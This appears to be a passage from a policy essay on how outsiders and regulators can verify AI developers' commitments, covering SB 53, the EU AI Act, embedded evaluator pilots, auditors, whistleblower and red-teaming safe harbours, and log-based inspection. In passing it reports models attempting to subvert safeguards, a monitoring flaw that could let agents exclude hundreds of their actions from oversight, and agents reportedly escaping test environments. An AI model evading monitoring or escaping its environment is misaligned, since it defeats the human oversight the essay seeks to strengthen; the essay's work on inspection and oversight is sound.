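The two laws only partly cover internal use. Under SB 53, deploying a model means making it available to a third party, so a model that only employees use needs no transparency report. Large developers must still send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set out in writing. SB 53 exempts these summaries from public records requests. In the EU, an explanatory passage in the AI Act exempts models that a company uses purely for internal processes, but adds that models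 with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A company and the Commission could easily disagree about what this means for an unreleased model.

OpenAI (2026) introduced its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit both laws. The framework covers models that the company has released, but it covers internal deployment only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. OpenAI says it does more. EconoTimes reports that the company monitors all internal use involving tools and requires a model to pass a safety review before employees can use it outside the research environment. These safeguards are useful if they work, but a reader of the post can't check either of them.

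METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows what outsiders can learn when companies cooperate. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got access to the participating companies' most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. It wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. Readers can trust METR's findings more than a company's own announcement, but they can't know what the public report leaves out, because the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

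### When the developer doesn't know

The AI company's own records may not be enough either. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in an American strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. The US military's Maven system, made by the software company Palantir, was reportedly using Claude at the time. Amodei said a human makes the final decision in such cases.

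When a model runs inside a customer's product, on a network the developer can't see, the developer may have no record of what anyone asked it. If Anthropic promised that nobody would use Claude to choose targets, the evidence of whether the promise was kept would be in the logs of the military or its contractor. Finding nothing on Anthropic's own servers would not show that the company had kept its promise. The AI Act wouldn't give outsiders access to those logs, since it doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military purposes. An inspector with authority over the military would have to get them, and a developer that wants to make such a promise would need a contract that lets it or an independent auditor see them.

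### Outside auditors

In September 2026 six companies signed an AI safety accord with the White House that contained four commitments but no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the deadlines that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since accepted. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance.

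In January, anyone will be able to check whether a company has announced its timetable and named an auditor. The other commitments are much harder to check. A company can form a safety team just by changing a few employees' job titles, and it can miss the board meeting without breaking its promise, because it promised only to aim for one. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. The scope of the audits will matter most for checking deployment claims, because reviewing a safety policy doesn't show an auditor whether a withdrawn model is still running.

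### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work within an AI company for weeks or months. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) records that in September 2026 leading AI companies committed to giving these evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would put evaluators inside the leading companies and let the government block risky training.

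On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, the interpretability company Goodfire and the nonprofit research lab Transluce. A six-person team from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Internal deployment is one of the stages they will examine.

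Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff have six weeks from early December to review how well OpenAI's internal tests catch deception and similar behaviour. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access they request. It also approves the staff, sees the report before publication and can request redactions.

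The terms bar Transluce from publishing any results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority will read them. But the public will learn only about released models, which outsiders could already test to some extent.

Transluce warns that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, makes the same complaint about the whole programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI answered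 that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more people.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots and the choice of partners but concludes that the pilots don't meet the September pledge of employee-level access made by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He is right, judging by the published terms. An employee can ask a colleague whether an old model is still running, and most of these assessors can't. OpenAI's description of the pilots covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring. It doesn't mention checking whether a training pause or a withdrawal took place, though this would be a much smaller job than judging whether a model is deceptive.

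Having evaluators inside a company also doesn't guarantee that anyone checks its fixes. Reuters reported that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during an earlier pilot. One could have let agents exclude hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified this.

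### Protecting employees and researchers

Employees can reveal things that no test can, at some risk to their careers. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation of that law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. It also requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. The EU extends its general whistleblower rules to breaches of the AI Act.

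These protections are a poor fit for the promises in the table. SB 53 does not protect a billing engineer who notices that customers are getting a cheaper model than they paid for, although other laws may. An employee who reveals that the company kept training during a voluntary pause may have to show that a law was involved, for example because the company misled the public about catastrophic risk. OpenAI lets its staff flag safety incidents for possible publication, but disagreements go to the company's own Safety Advisory Group, according to EconoTimes. A law protecting any employee who reports a materially false statement about which models a company is running or training would cover these cases.

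A good test by outside researchers may break the provider's terms of service, which can forbid multiple accounts, automated requests or attempts to get past a safeguard. The provider can end the research by closing the account, and some researchers may give up earlier for fear of a lawsuit. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked companies to promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith or suspend their accounts.

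Researchers who test models from outside have partial legal protection in the United States. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to bring computer hacking charges over good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account. It also may not cover a researcher who counts how often a chatbot refuses questions in Spanish, because that is not obviously security research.

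A safe harbour for this kind of work should apply after the testing. Many schemes would ask researchers to register first, which would make it easy for providers to evade audits. Instead, a researcher could deposit a sealed plan with a university or regulator before starting, test through ordinary accounts, and show the plan if the provider complained. The plan would limit the number of requests and forbid collecting other people's data. The researcher would also have to tell the provider about any dangerous flaw before publishing it.

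### Objections to inspection

Apollo Research's inspection pilot alone will take 24 person-months, and a small company could not support several teams doing that much work. Most of the promises in the table cost far less to check. Hourly monitoring of an endpoint can cost less than a dollar a year, and an auditor checking only whether a model was off in July needs a few days with the logs. The expensive inspections can be limited to the largest developers, using thresholds like those in SB 53 and the AI Act. This would partly address the worry that heavy rules protect big companies from smaller rivals.

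Companies also object that inspectors would see trade secrets. This objection is partly valid for training methods but weaker for deployment status, because a hash can show which weights a company served without revealing them. The AI Act binds the Commission and its experts to confidentiality. SB 53 lets a developer redact trade secrets from what it publishes, but the developer has to explain why and keep the full text for five years. Transluce's agreement lets it disclose publicly if redactions affected its conclusions. That is a sensible compromise, although readers still have to take the conclusions partly on trust.

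Security is a more serious concern, because a foreign intelligence service could bribe or hack anyone with access to unreleased models, and a list of unfixed weaknesses would be valuable to thieves. OpenAI reduces the risk by giving its assessors devices and workspace on its own premises. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also wants time to fix what the assessors find before they publish it. This is normal practice for a software flaw, but it makes no sense for a finding that a supposedly withdrawn model is still running, because publishing that wouldn't help an attacker and the delay would serve only the company.

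The hardest objection is that inspectors may come to depend on the companies they inspect. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but it relies on the company for computing power, approval of its staff and any further access. An organisation that publishes an embarrassing report might not be invited back. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which address individuals' conflicts of interest better than organisations'. It would be better for a regulator to choose the inspectors and pay them from a levy on the industry. The Commission can already appoint its own experts under the AI Act. Regulators can also get too close to an industry, so outside testers who don't depend on the company are useful even where inspectors have full access.

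### From an alarm to an inspection

Outside evidence helps an inspector most by showing where to look. Suppose a provider secretly breaks a promise on five days in a year. An inspector who checks the logs for 20 randomly chosen days has about a 25% chance of including at least one of those five. If a drift monitor has dated a change to within an hour, the inspector can start with the logs from that hour.

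Once the tester has confirmed the alarm, they can ask the provider a narrow question, such as which model, system prompt and router settings the endpoint used before and after that hour. If the provider refuses to answer or its answer doesn't fit the data, the tester can go to a regulator. Under Article 89 of the AI Act, a business that builds products on a general-purpose model can file a complaint against the model's provider and could attach the monitor's results. Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a formal alert, but only about serious matters such as a concrete risk across the EU. In California, the attorney general can investigate and sue, and a lawsuit usually lets the state demand internal records. According to EconoTimes, the state sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which the company's agents escaped from test environments.

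Outsiders will rarely see a sign that a developer has broken a commitment about pauses or internal deployment, so a regulator needs random inspections and employees who are willing to talk.

None of this works if the company didn't keep the right records. A regulator would need at least:

- a register of model versions, with a hash of each set of weights and the times at which each public name pointed to it
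- a history of the serving stack, including every system prompt, classifier, router rule and default setting, with the time of each change
- counts of the requests that each version answered, by channel and type of user, including employees, internal software and fallbacks
- a log of training jobs, with start and stop times, the machines they used and the saved copies of the weights
- copies of every notice to customers and every published report, with dates

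OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. These documents would also give an inspector a dated record of who decided to continue a run and why.

A company could rewrite its records once it knew an inspector was coming. If it sent the regulator a hash of each day's log every evening, the regulator could detect any later edit. The hash can't show that the log was true when the company wrote it, but outside testers can help by giving the regulator the identifiers of requests they have sent, to check against the log. If the company had left out a random 1% of requests, a check of 200 identifiers would have an 87% chance of finding at least one missing.
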